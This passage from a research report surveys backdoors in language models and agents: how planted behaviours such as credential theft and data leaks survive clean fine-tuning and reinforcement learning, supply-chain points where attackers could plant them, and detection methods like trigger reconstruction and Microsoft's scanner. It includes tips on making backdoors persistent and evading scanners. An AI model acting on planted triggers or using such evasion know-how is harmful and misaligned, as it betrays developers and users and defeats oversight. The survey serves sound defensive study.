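Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so the inner product between the two gradients is often close to zero. But a language model uses many of the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs, so clean training can still disturb the backdoor. In all three coding models, the measured inner product was slightly negative before the clean fine-tuning, which fits the backdoor's decline afterwards.

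### Why strong backdoors last longer

A backdoor's initial strength also affects how much of it remains after later training. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a backdoored model whose gradients overlapped with those of clean training to about the same degree. After the same clean fine-tuning, the versions with the weakest backdoors had an attack success rate of 23%, and those with the strongest had rates of up to 95%.

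A simple model shows why. Suppose the agent chooses between the attacker's action and a normal one, and each clean training step lowers the log-odds of the attacker's action by 0.003. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the agent takes the action to the probability that it doesn't. They are about 2.9 for a probability of 95% and 10.8 for 99.998%.

| Clean steps | Backdoor that starts at 95% | Backdoor that starts at 99.998% |
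|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 99.96% |
| 3,000 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 4,000 | 0.01% | 24% |

Both backdoors work almost every time at the start, and clean training weakens them at the same rate. After 1,000 steps, though, the second looks unaffected. A high attack success rate after a short period of clean training therefore doesn't show that the backdoor is permanent. A developer who knows the trigger, as researchers do in these experiments, would learn more from tracking the probability of the attacker's response than from counting successes.

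An attacker can deliberately make a backdoor more persistent before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues showed that doing so raised the backdoor's final success rate from 20% to 76% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

### When clean training stops helping

More training on the same clean data may do little to remove a planted behaviour. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and the attack success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. A further 800 updates left it at 16%. When they switched to 4,871 records that the model hadn't seen, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

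The formula suggests a reason. The model had already gone through the original records almost five times in the first round of fine-tuning. Once a model fits its training data well, the clean gradient and its effect on the backdoor become small. New records produce new gradients. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new records, because the new data also got more updates and came from failed attempts to fix software, while the original records all came from successful ones. Zhan and colleagues also don't show that the model remained as useful after training on failures.

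### Two studies of clean fine-tuning that disagree

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found backdoors that were much more persistent. They poisoned 50% of the training examples in a customer-service test and 25% in a web-browsing test to make agents leak private information. After they fine-tuned the agents on clean data, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in customer service and at 100% in web browsing.

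In the web-browsing experiment, the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious examples removed. Boisvert and colleagues had expected this to be a strong defence because it gave the agent many examples of normal behaviour in familiar situations. But none of those examples contained the trigger, so the agent could learn from all of them without changing what it did when the trigger appeared.

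The two studies may differ mainly in how much clean training they used. In the customer-service setting, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 5,000 examples, nearly all of them general examples of tool use. The coding models trained on 24,000 records, counting repeats, and each record could be very long. If backdoors weaken gradually before their success rate drops, the two studies may have measured different points in the same process. They also used different models, tasks and triggers, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

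Chance or small differences in the data may also matter. In an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, which divided the data differently, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was 40% rather than 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 49% rather than 8% in the 3-billion-parameter one. The earlier version allowed some overlap between the data for planting the backdoor and the data for clean training, but the two sets shared only two complete records. The figures of 8%, 20% and 7% are therefore best treated as rough estimates of how much of a backdoor survives.

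The coding backdoor also made the 30-billion-parameter model much worse at solving software problems. It solved 101 of 300 before the attack and 20 afterwards. A developer who compared the supplied model with the original would probably have rejected it, whether or not the backdoor would have lasted.

### Why reinforcement learning often leaves a backdoor alone

After the clean fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues trained their coding models with reinforcement learning on software tasks. The attack success rates went from 8%, 20% and 7% to 7%, 20% and 8%. With only 100 test prompts per model, changes of one point are too small to distinguish from chance.

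Boisvert and colleagues got the same result with a much stronger backdoor. Their customer-service agent completed 35.4% of ordinary tasks before reinforcement learning and 45.3% afterwards, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. Hu and colleagues' agent, which acquired its backdoor in pretraining, also kept it. In the largest model, the attack with the ordinary-looking trigger succeeded 91.3% of the time after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rare-string backdoor was much weaker, and its success rate fell from 13.8% to 10.5%.

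All three studies used GRPO, a method in which the model attempts each task several times. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If the trigger never appears during training, the agent never carries out the malicious action, so GRPO never penalises it.

Even if the trigger did appear, a reward based only on finishing the task might not remove the planted behaviour. Suppose an agent makes four attempts, leaks data in all of them, and completes the task twice. The successful attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so training reinforces whatever the successful attempts did differently, which doesn't include leaking. If only the successful attempts had leaked data, training would reinforce the leak. Boisvert and colleagues make a similar argument about rewards, but they tested only tasks without the trigger.

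The amount of training also matters. In the coding experiment, fine-tuning used 3,000 updates with a step size of 0.00005, while reinforcement learning used 150 updates with a maximum step size of 0.0000005. The number of updates multiplied by the step size was at least 2,000 times as large for fine-tuning. The weights probably changed very little during reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would leave a backdoor in place if developers ran it for much longer.

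Sometimes the backdoor even got stronger. In the 30-billion-parameter coding model, its success rate rose from 6% to 12% when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task. That could be chance, but a rise from 51% to 70% in the earlier version of the experiment is harder to attribute to chance. Hubinger and colleagues also saw a slight increase in one of their reinforcement-learning runs. They suggested that it might be noise, or that the model had become more capable in general and therefore better at the malicious task too. Zhan and colleagues do not explain the increases they found.

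### Preference training that opposes the behaviour

Clean preference training was far more effective in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026). Their backdoor made a model answer harmful requests when an ordinary-looking sentence followed the request. They planted it by poisoning the examples that taught the model to refuse, and poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%.

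The researchers then trained the models on clean human judgements about which of two answers was less harmful. They tried DPO, which trains the model directly on the pairs of answers, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model trained on those pairs. Both methods brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models tested.

Hu and colleagues also used DPO in post-training, but it barely affected the ordinary-looking trigger, which had a success rate of 92.0% before DPO and 91.3% after. The result probably differs from Sanderson and colleagues' because safety training discourages harmful answers but not an agent's command, as with the jailbreak planted in pretraining. Sanderson and colleagues' trigger was also just an extra sentence, so the model probably handled requests with and without it similarly, and learning to refuse one kind affected the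 other.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training only deactivated the backdoor, because the behaviour came back when they poisoned the preference data too. In most of those runs, however, the poisoned preference data replaced the clean data, so the models never had clean preference training first. The results show that later poisoned data can preserve an earlier backdoor, but they are weak evidence that it can revive one that clean training has switched off.

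One experiment did test the right order, putting a Llama model with the backdoor through clean DPO and then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return, which suggests that clean DPO had removed most of it.

With PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had almost no lasting effect, but poisoning both planted a working backdoor in the larger models. An auditor who tests each dataset separately could therefore miss the danger.

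### Training away one backdoor to remove another

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to behave normally when the trigger is present. Unlike ordinary clean data, these examples train directly against the backdoor. Developers rarely know an attacker's trigger, but training a model to ignore one trigger can also weaken others.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* on six language models with up to eight backdoors each. The backdoors made the models switch to French or German, turn positive or negative, write in all capitals or all lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. The researchers then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time by inserting it into ordinary text and leaving the rest unchanged.

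In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. But the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues think fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than backdoors that make a general change in style. Removal carried over more easily from one backdoor to another when training each one away changed the model's internal activity in similar ways.

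The control run had 20 training steps with 1,024 passages of text in each, and none of the passages contained a trigger. The backdoors worked as well afterwards as before. In the removal runs, 1% of the passages, or about 205 in total, contained one trigger each. Those few examples account for the different result, which supports the idea that clean text gives little signal against a backdoor, at least over a short run.

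Huang and colleagues tried a more practical version of this defence on an 8-billion-parameter agent. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's unknown backdoor. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the attacker's in about 56% of cases. In 44 others, the attacker's backdoor survived in some form. It still worked in 15, had weakened in 10, and in 19 the attacker's trigger set off the developer's backdoor instead. Training the agent to ignore the developer's trigger then removed nearly all the attacker's backdoors that had survived.

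Backdoors were harder to erase when an attacker planted several at once. When the agent had two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them. But if the developer knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained the agent to ignore it, the success rate of the other backdoors fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases (87%). When the developer knew none of the triggers and used a new backdoor instead, 19 of 21 fell below 5%.

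These results may overstate how well the defences would work against real attacks. Huang and colleagues' agents learned to announce that they had detected a trigger before carrying out the malicious action. The announcements were very similar for different triggers, so the backdoors may have had more in common than backdoors planted by independent attackers would. In Bouger and colleagues' models, every trigger consisted of three unusual words. A defence that works across backdoors made in the same way may not work on one made differently.

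An agent can also keep recognising a trigger after training has stopped it from acting on it. In three of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned to say that it had seen the trigger and then refuse the malicious instruction. It still recognised the trigger every time but almost never acted on it. In another case, the agent behaved normally after the defence, but its middle layers still showed traces of the trigger. Nobody knows how easily further training could turn such traces back into a working backdoor.

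This kind of training pairs a real trigger with normal behaviour, which the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* did not do. Training without the trigger can still help, though, as simulated alignment data nearly eliminated Souly and colleagues' German backdoor without containing its trigger.

### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

Trained behaviour may also fade because a language model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. If they are right, a behaviour planted in pretraining should be harder to remove than one planted in fine-tuning.

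Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so a change in how well it compresses a dataset measures what it has learned or forgotten. Let *D*₁ be the large pretraining dataset, *D*₂ the much smaller alignment dataset, and *D*₃ a small amount of further training data. Ji and colleagues derive that, as *D*₃ grows, compression of the alignment data worsens faster than compression of the pretraining data by a factor of roughly

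$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times the size of the alignment dataset, the model should lose its fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The theory makes strong simplifications. It assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. It also describes a model that fits all three datasets at once, while real training uses them one after another, and the latest data can have a large influence.

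In the first experiment, researchers tested whether it is easier to train a model backwards than forwards. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The result could also mean that the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

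In the second experiment, models first learned to write positive film reviews or give safe answers, and were then trained on negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models with more of the positive or safe training did better at first, but got worse more quickly during the reversal. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in versions of a small model with more pretraining. This shows that good behaviour can be easy to reverse, but not that models drift back by themselves, because the later training directly opposed the earlier behaviour.

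Evidence on whether harmless later training weakens the effects of earlier training is mixed. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model lost some of its alignment training and moved back towards the base model's behaviour after further training on unrelated, harmless data. A version that had also been midtrained on the intended behaviour resisted this better, but the experiment used only one training run for each version. Tice and colleagues found no such drift when they trained their models on Python and multiple-choice questions.

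The choice of later data may explain some of the disagreement. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that most of the reversion is caused by examples with large gradients, where the target answer differs most from what the aligned model would have predicted. In the first-order formula, a larger clean gradient can also damage another behaviour more if it points in the wrong direction.

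How strongly later training affects the model's response to the trigger explains more of the backdoor results than when the attacker planted the backdoor. Drift towards pretraining could explain why Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor survived and why the coding backdoor, planted in fine-tuning, declined. But it doesn't explain why Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors, also planted in fine-tuning, barely declined. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either, since the poison made up only 0.1% of Hu and colleagues' pretraining text.

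### What survived which training

The table gives the main results, but its percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies counted success differently. For example, Hu and colleagues' figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

| Planted behaviour | Later training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code or a hostile reply (Hubinger and colleagues) | Supervised, reinforcement and adversarial training | Still worked, especially in larger models |
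| Attacker's command from pretraining, ordinary trigger (Hu and colleagues) | Clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | 92.7% |
| Data leak by an agent (Boisvert and colleagues) | Clean fine-tuning | Above 90% in customer service, 100% in web browsing |
| Data leak by an agent (Boisvert and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | 99.6% |
| Credential theft by a coding agent (Zhan and colleagues) | Clean fine-tuning | 7% to 20% |
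| Credential theft by a coding agent (Zhan and colleagues) | Clean fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7% to 20% |
| Answers to harmful requests (Sanderson and colleagues) | Clean preference training | Near zero |
| Changes in language, tone or letter case (Bouger and colleagues) | A short run on clean text | About the same as before |
| Changes in language, tone or letter case (Bouger and colleagues) | Training to ignore a different trigger | Often much lower |
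| Several malicious actions in one agent (Huang and colleagues) | Training to ignore one of the attacker's triggers | Below 5% for 52 of 60 others |
| Fixed trigger detector in an image classifier's architecture (Bober-Irizar and colleagues) | Retraining from scratch | Still reduced accuracy to about chance |

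## Where in the supply chain could an attacker make these changes?

An attacker could make changes at almost any point in the supply chain, but the easiest points to reach give the least control. Anyone can post text on a web page that a developer may later collect. An attacker who wants to change the weights, the architecture or the training code needs a role that the developer trusts, such as model supplier or maintainer of a software library.

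Researchers have made most of these attacks work in a laboratory. For web text, they have also assessed whether an outsider could get the necessary access. Evidence from real systems is rarer, and most of it concerns break-ins that could have let an attacker plant a behaviour, not confirmed cases of planted behaviour.

| Point of access | What an attacker there could change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
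| Public web text | Part of the pretraining mixture | Laboratory, plus estimates of access |
| Data contractors | Fine-tuning examples and preference judgements | Laboratory |
| Model hubs | Weights and architecture files | Laboratory, plus suspicious files that nobody has confirmed as backdoors |
| Copied architecture code | Architecture | Laboratory |
| Software libraries | Loss calculation, data augmentation, data order | Laboratory, plus real break-ins |
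| Random number generators | Starting weights, data order, dropout | Laboratory, plus a weakened generator in real cryptography software |
| Compilers | How the finished model carries out its calculations | Laboratory |
| Chips | How the finished model rounds its calculations | Laboratory |
| Cloud training services | Anything in the training run | Laboratory |
| Insiders | Whatever their job lets them change | Laboratory, with researchers in the insider's role |

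### Text from the web and from contractors

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in time for its data dumps, which are downloadable copies of the whole encyclopedia. Developers train models on these dumps because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but if the dump software copies an article before the correction, the false text stays in that dump permanently.

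The software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach each one. They estimated that an attacker could, on average, time an edit to within an hour of the copying. About 32% of reversals took longer than an hour. Their final estimate of the share of edits that would be copied is much lower, because they counted an edit only if it was made before the earliest time the software could have copied the article and would have lasted until the latest possible time.

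Carlini and colleagues worked from edit histories and changed nothing on Wikipedia. A real attacker would face bans and limits on how fast an account can edit, so they doubt that anyone could reach 6.5% in practice. However, their estimate allows only one attempt per article, and some smaller Wikipedias were easier targets, with rates of up to 25.3%.

The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing. They suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each dump by a day so that it would include moderators' corrections. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem. It stopped producing the mid-month dump in January 2026 and has deprecated the old dump format, according to entries on Phabricator, its public task tracker. These changes may be unrelated to the attack,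 but they mean that the 6.5% figure applies to an older process.

Carlini and colleagues also found a cheap way to tamper with image datasets. Many of these datasets are lists of links, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain name in one of the links expires, anyone can buy it and put different images there. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, for $60. In a simulated attack that replaced 1,000 of them, the trained model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

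Six of the ten datasets in the study now include a hash of each image, so a developer can reject any image that has changed. This check stops the attack but also rejects harmless images that someone has resized or re-encoded. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals.

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites, where an attacker can't predict what a developer will collect. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted in a comment section would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. When they substituted their own text for those comments in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% of it survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed a standard set of filters. The chance for a randomly chosen page is therefore

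$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.00134.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section, so the attacker could probably automate the posting.

The comparison with 250 documents makes the attack look easier than it is, though. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents that planted the gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens. To match the total amount of text, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set and would have to try over 6 million pages. Many real sites also block automated posting, and a test on saved pages can't measure the effect of that.

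Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Using adverts to put text on other people's pages didn't work, because the plain text that crawlers collect didn't include the adverts' content.

The poison also affected trained models less than the attacker's access might suggest. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% poison, their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. Zhang and colleagues had found that a similar preference survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it isn't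 clear how well this kind of poisoning lasts.

Data contractors have more direct access, because they write the examples and judgements that developers use in post-training. A contractor who supplied only 2% of a fine-tuning dataset could plant a backdoor like the one in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment. But the contractor could be caught, because a dataset of a few thousand examples, like the one in that experiment, is small enough for someone to read, and the developer knows who supplied the examples.

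### Models inherited from another company

A company that adapts someone else's model inherits everything in its weights. For example, the AI coding company Cursor built Composer 2, a programming agent released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains the choice by how well the model predicted Cursor's own code, what it knew about programming, how well it kept track of a program's state, and how efficiently it would run. A model with a backdoor could do well on all of these. Cursor may also have checked for security problems, but its stated reasons were about performance.

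To make Composer 2, Cursor continued pretraining the Kimi base on a mixture that was mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on programming tasks, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. A Cursor executive said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base. Composer 2 had far more later training than the models in the persistence experiments, so that training might weaken a backdoor more. It still wouldn't guarantee removal, because clean training that doesn't affect how the model responds to the trigger can leave the backdoor in place.

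Customers couldn't take Composer 2's origin into account at first, because Cursor confirmed it only after users noticed references to Kimi. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised partnership, through a training and hosting platform run by Fireworks AI. At least three companies therefore helped supply or train the model, which shows how many organisations a customer may have to trust without knowing it. None of this suggests that Kimi K2.5 or Composer 2 contains a backdoor.

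An attacker in this position doesn't need to see the later developer's data. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knew only what kind of work the agent would do and what software would run it. Cursor has since begun training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Training from scratch avoids the risk from inherited weights, but not the risk from poisoned web text or tampered software.

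Smaller developers often get their models from public hubs such as Hugging Face, where almost anyone can upload a file. Files in some formats can run hidden programs when a user opens them, so security guides recommend formats that don't allow this. But a backdoor built into the model's own calculations doesn't need a separate program. Ring and Divyanshu built one that kept working after they converted the model to ONNX and then to TensorRT, two formats that users generally consider safe.

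### Code that runs during training

A developer who trains a model from scratch on private data still relies on code written by other people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing only the code that calculates the loss. During training, the altered code makes copies of the developer's examples, adds the trigger, and gives them the attacker's label. It then adds the loss on these copies to the ordinary loss:

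$$L = w_1 L_{\text{ordinary}} + w_2 L_{\text{backdoor}}.$$

Training lowers the total loss, so the model learns its normal task and the backdoor together. The code adjusts the two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, so that neither task dominates training. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model, and the stored dataset stays clean.

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) argues that the usual software tests wouldn't catch this attack, because training on the main task still goes as expected. Many machine-learning projects don't test whether their training code is correct at all. However, processing the extra examples takes more computing time, and anyone who reads the code can see the added lines.

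An attacker can also tamper with the code for data augmentation. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes three ways to do it. The simplest hides the trigger among ordinary image changes. Another uses a neural network to generate the new images and stores the backdoor in that network's weights, so reading the code wouldn't reveal it. The last combines normal distortions, and someone who inspected the altered images would find every label correct.

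The loss-function attack exploits inductive bias only in the loose sense, because the model trains on triggered examples with the wrong labels. The augmentation attack with correct labels is closer to the strict sense, as is the attack in which the attacker chose which genuine images a model saw. Data loaders, dropout and random number generators usually come from the same libraries, so someone who could alter a library could also attempt the attacks on those components.

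### Compilers and chips

Before a developer puts a model into service, a compiler often translates it into faster instructions for a particular chip. This can change the order of the arithmetic, which can change the result because computers round after every step. For example, in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.4 to 10,000,000 and then subtracting 10,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds to 10,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.4.

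Compiling a model normally changes its outputs far too little to matter. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured differences of less than about a millionth in ordinary models. They then built models that amplify these differences internally, but only when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger did nothing and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong. After compilation, the attack worked on every triggered input, while answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. This held for six models and three unmodified compilers.

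The attacker only has to supply the model, because the victim's own compiler activates the backdoor. A developer who tests the model only before compiling it would miss the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also report "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models from Hugging Face. They looked for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that the tiny changes from compilation could change the answer. Finding such triggers doesn't mean that anyone had planted a backdoor in these models.

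The same model can also produce slightly different results on different chips. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, give an example in which a sum that should equal 1 came to 0.99999994 on one Nvidia chip and 0.99999905 on another. To exploit such gaps, they adjusted an image classifier until one chosen image was almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, then rearranged the model's arithmetic or flipped a few bits in its weights until the two chips gave different answers.

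Across five Nvidia devices, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on average, except on one network where two of the devices gave identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. An attacker could escape notice because an investigator who reran the image on a different chip might get the right answer. But the attacker has to choose each image in advance, and the method stopped working with more than about four images per model. The attack is also only loosely a backdoor, since the input contains no trigger.

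Both attacks fit the idea of inductive bias only loosely, because the attacker manipulates a model that has already learned its task. Langford and colleagues note that other researchers have put backdoors directly into compilers and hardware. Those attacks would require access to the company that makes the compiler or chip, or to its products before they reach the customer.

### Attackers who work together

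Two attackers with limited access can sometimes do more together than either could alone. Duddu and colleagues surveyed this kind of cooperation. In one version, one attacker poisons the training data so that the other, a customer of the finished model, can extract more private information from the model. The poison increases the difference between how the model responds to examples it trained on and how it responds to other examples, which helps the customer work out whose records were in the training set.

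In another version, both attackers are customers. One sends a model many slightly altered inputs to find some that fool it, and would normally discard the rest. The other can buy those inputs and the model's answers and use them to train a copy of the model. Duddu and colleagues predicted further combinations of attacks from what each attack needs and produces, and confirmed five of them in experiments.

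Most of this work concerns theft and privacy, so it adds little evidence about behaviours that outlast later training. The most relevant result is still from Sanderson and colleagues, who found that poisoning two stages of post-training could plant a backdoor when poisoning either stage alone could not. The two poisoners could be different people, such as contractors who supply different datasets.

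### What has happened outside the laboratory

Attackers have broken into machine-learning software. In late 2022, someone compromised a package installed automatically with the test version of PyTorch, a widely used training library, and many users had to reinstall PyTorch. Langford and colleagues also describe malicious users who took over the names of earlier models on Hugging Face, so that software requesting a model by name could receive a different one. A weakness in PyTorch's automated build system also allowed outsiders to insert their own code.

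Break-ins like these would give an attacker the access needed for many of the attacks on training code. They are not evidence that anyone has used that access to plant a behaviour in a model, and an attacker who controls a developer's computer may have easier ways to make money, such as stealing passwords.

The research on these attacks doesn't establish any case of a covert backdoor of this kind in a major model. In the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) said there were about 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning but almost no real attacks. He and his colleagues had searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a company that resells domain names and was showing adverts.

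This is only slightly reassuring, because the search covered one method of attack and two datasets, and a good backdoor would leave a model's normal behaviour unchanged.

### Access, reach and the risk of being caught

An attacker who tampers with a popular library could reach the most victims, since one altered library can affect every project that uses it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) makes this point about the loss-function attack. But many people can read an open library's code, and its public history records who changed what. The attacker also can't test the result, because the victims' data and models stay private.

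Someone who posts poisoned text on the web needs the least access and could affect every developer who collects it. The attacker can't control how developers filter the text or train the model afterwards, and may wait months to find out whether the attack worked. Moderators could notice thousands of similar posts, and the text may remain in saved copies of the training data, but it would be hard to trace to a person.

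Architecture code falls in between. An attacker can publish an altered version under any name, but it affects only the developers who choose to use it. Langford and colleagues' small user study suggests that those developers may well not notice the change.

A cloud training service or an insider might reach only one developer but can control much more of the training process. An insider also knows which checks the company runs and can plan around them. Their main risk is that logs or signed records of the training run will show what they changed.

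The supplier of a popular base model is probably in the best position to carry out this kind of attack. It can train the model as many times as necessary, test the backdoor, and release only a version that works. Every company that builds on the model then inherits the same weights, usually without seeing the data or code that produced them. Because its name is on the model, the supplier has a lot to lose, but only if someone finds the backdoor and can show that it was deliberate.

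## Can planted behaviour be found by examining the finished model?

Auditors can find many planted behaviours by examining the finished model, but an attacker who knows how a test works can often evade it. In recent experiments on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the better tests caught 83% to 100% of fairly simple backdoors, with few or no false alarms. But each test requires the auditor to start with something, such as a rough idea of the trigger or a clean earlier version of the model.

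Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the trigger is rare. If one prompt in 10 million contains it, an auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing the planted behaviour. The methods below are meant to narrow the search.

### Probing the model's behaviour

The simplest approach is to run the model on many inputs that might resemble a trigger and look for odd results. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested this on LoRA adapters, small files of weight corrections that users download and add to a base model. The adapters were supposed to flag prompts containing instructions meant to hijack a language model. Lelle used 25 poisoned examples to train them to let through any such prompt that began by citing a particular internet standard.

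The detector puts short prefixes in front of malicious prompts and records how often each one makes the adapter classify them as harmless. It flags an adapter if one prefix's success rate stands out from the rest or if the average rate is high. On 34 adapters, this separated poisoned from clean ones perfectly when some prefixes shared words with the trigger. Without that overlap, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. Lelle calibrated the detector on these same adapters, which partly explains the lack of false alarms, although the threshold also worked unchanged on a larger model from the same family.

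An auditor can't easily tell which words to try. The poisoned adapters responded to 96% of malicious prompts that cited any document from the same series of standards, but to only 17% of those that cited another organisation's document in the same layout. Adapters for a different base model had learned to respond to the word "per" at the start of the citation. Searching for one prefix that stood out failed entirely when Lelle used a trigger made of common words.

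### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor can also let a program search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest patch that moves every image into a chosen class *t*. It solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(M((1-m)\,x + m\,p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

where the mask *m* selects the pixels to replace, *p* is the pattern that replaces them, ℓ is the loss, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The program repeats the search for every class. If nine classes need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth probably has a backdoor.

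Searching for a trigger works best when the trigger is a small, fixed patch. *DISTIL* (2025) points out that the search can find ordinary weaknesses of the classifier instead of a planted trigger, which causes false alarms on clean models.

Text is harder to search because a program can't change a word by 1% and check whether the result improves. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model propose triggers for text classifiers and used the classifier's loss as feedback. Retraining the classifiers on the proposed triggers with correct labels cut the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. But the method needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has.

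Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe another problem, which arises with models that write text. A classifier with ten classes has only ten target outputs, but the number of possible responses from a language model grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token responses, so an auditor can't run a separate search for each one.

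Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid this by extracting poisoned training examples from the model itself. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, prompts the model with special markers from its chat format, which can make it repeat text it memorised in training. Backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from the repeated text and checks how each one affects the model.

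A real trigger tends to change the model's internal attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token influences later ones. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also reduces the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

If a model spreads its probability evenly over 64 possible next tokens, the entropy is 6 bits. If the trigger raises one token's probability to 99% and the other 63 share the remainder equally, the entropy falls to about 0.14 bits. The drop is smaller when the planted behaviour allows many different outputs, such as insecure code, so the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response.

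The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor. Matsuoka adds that an attacker could train the model not to respond to inexact triggers, which would remove some of the clues.

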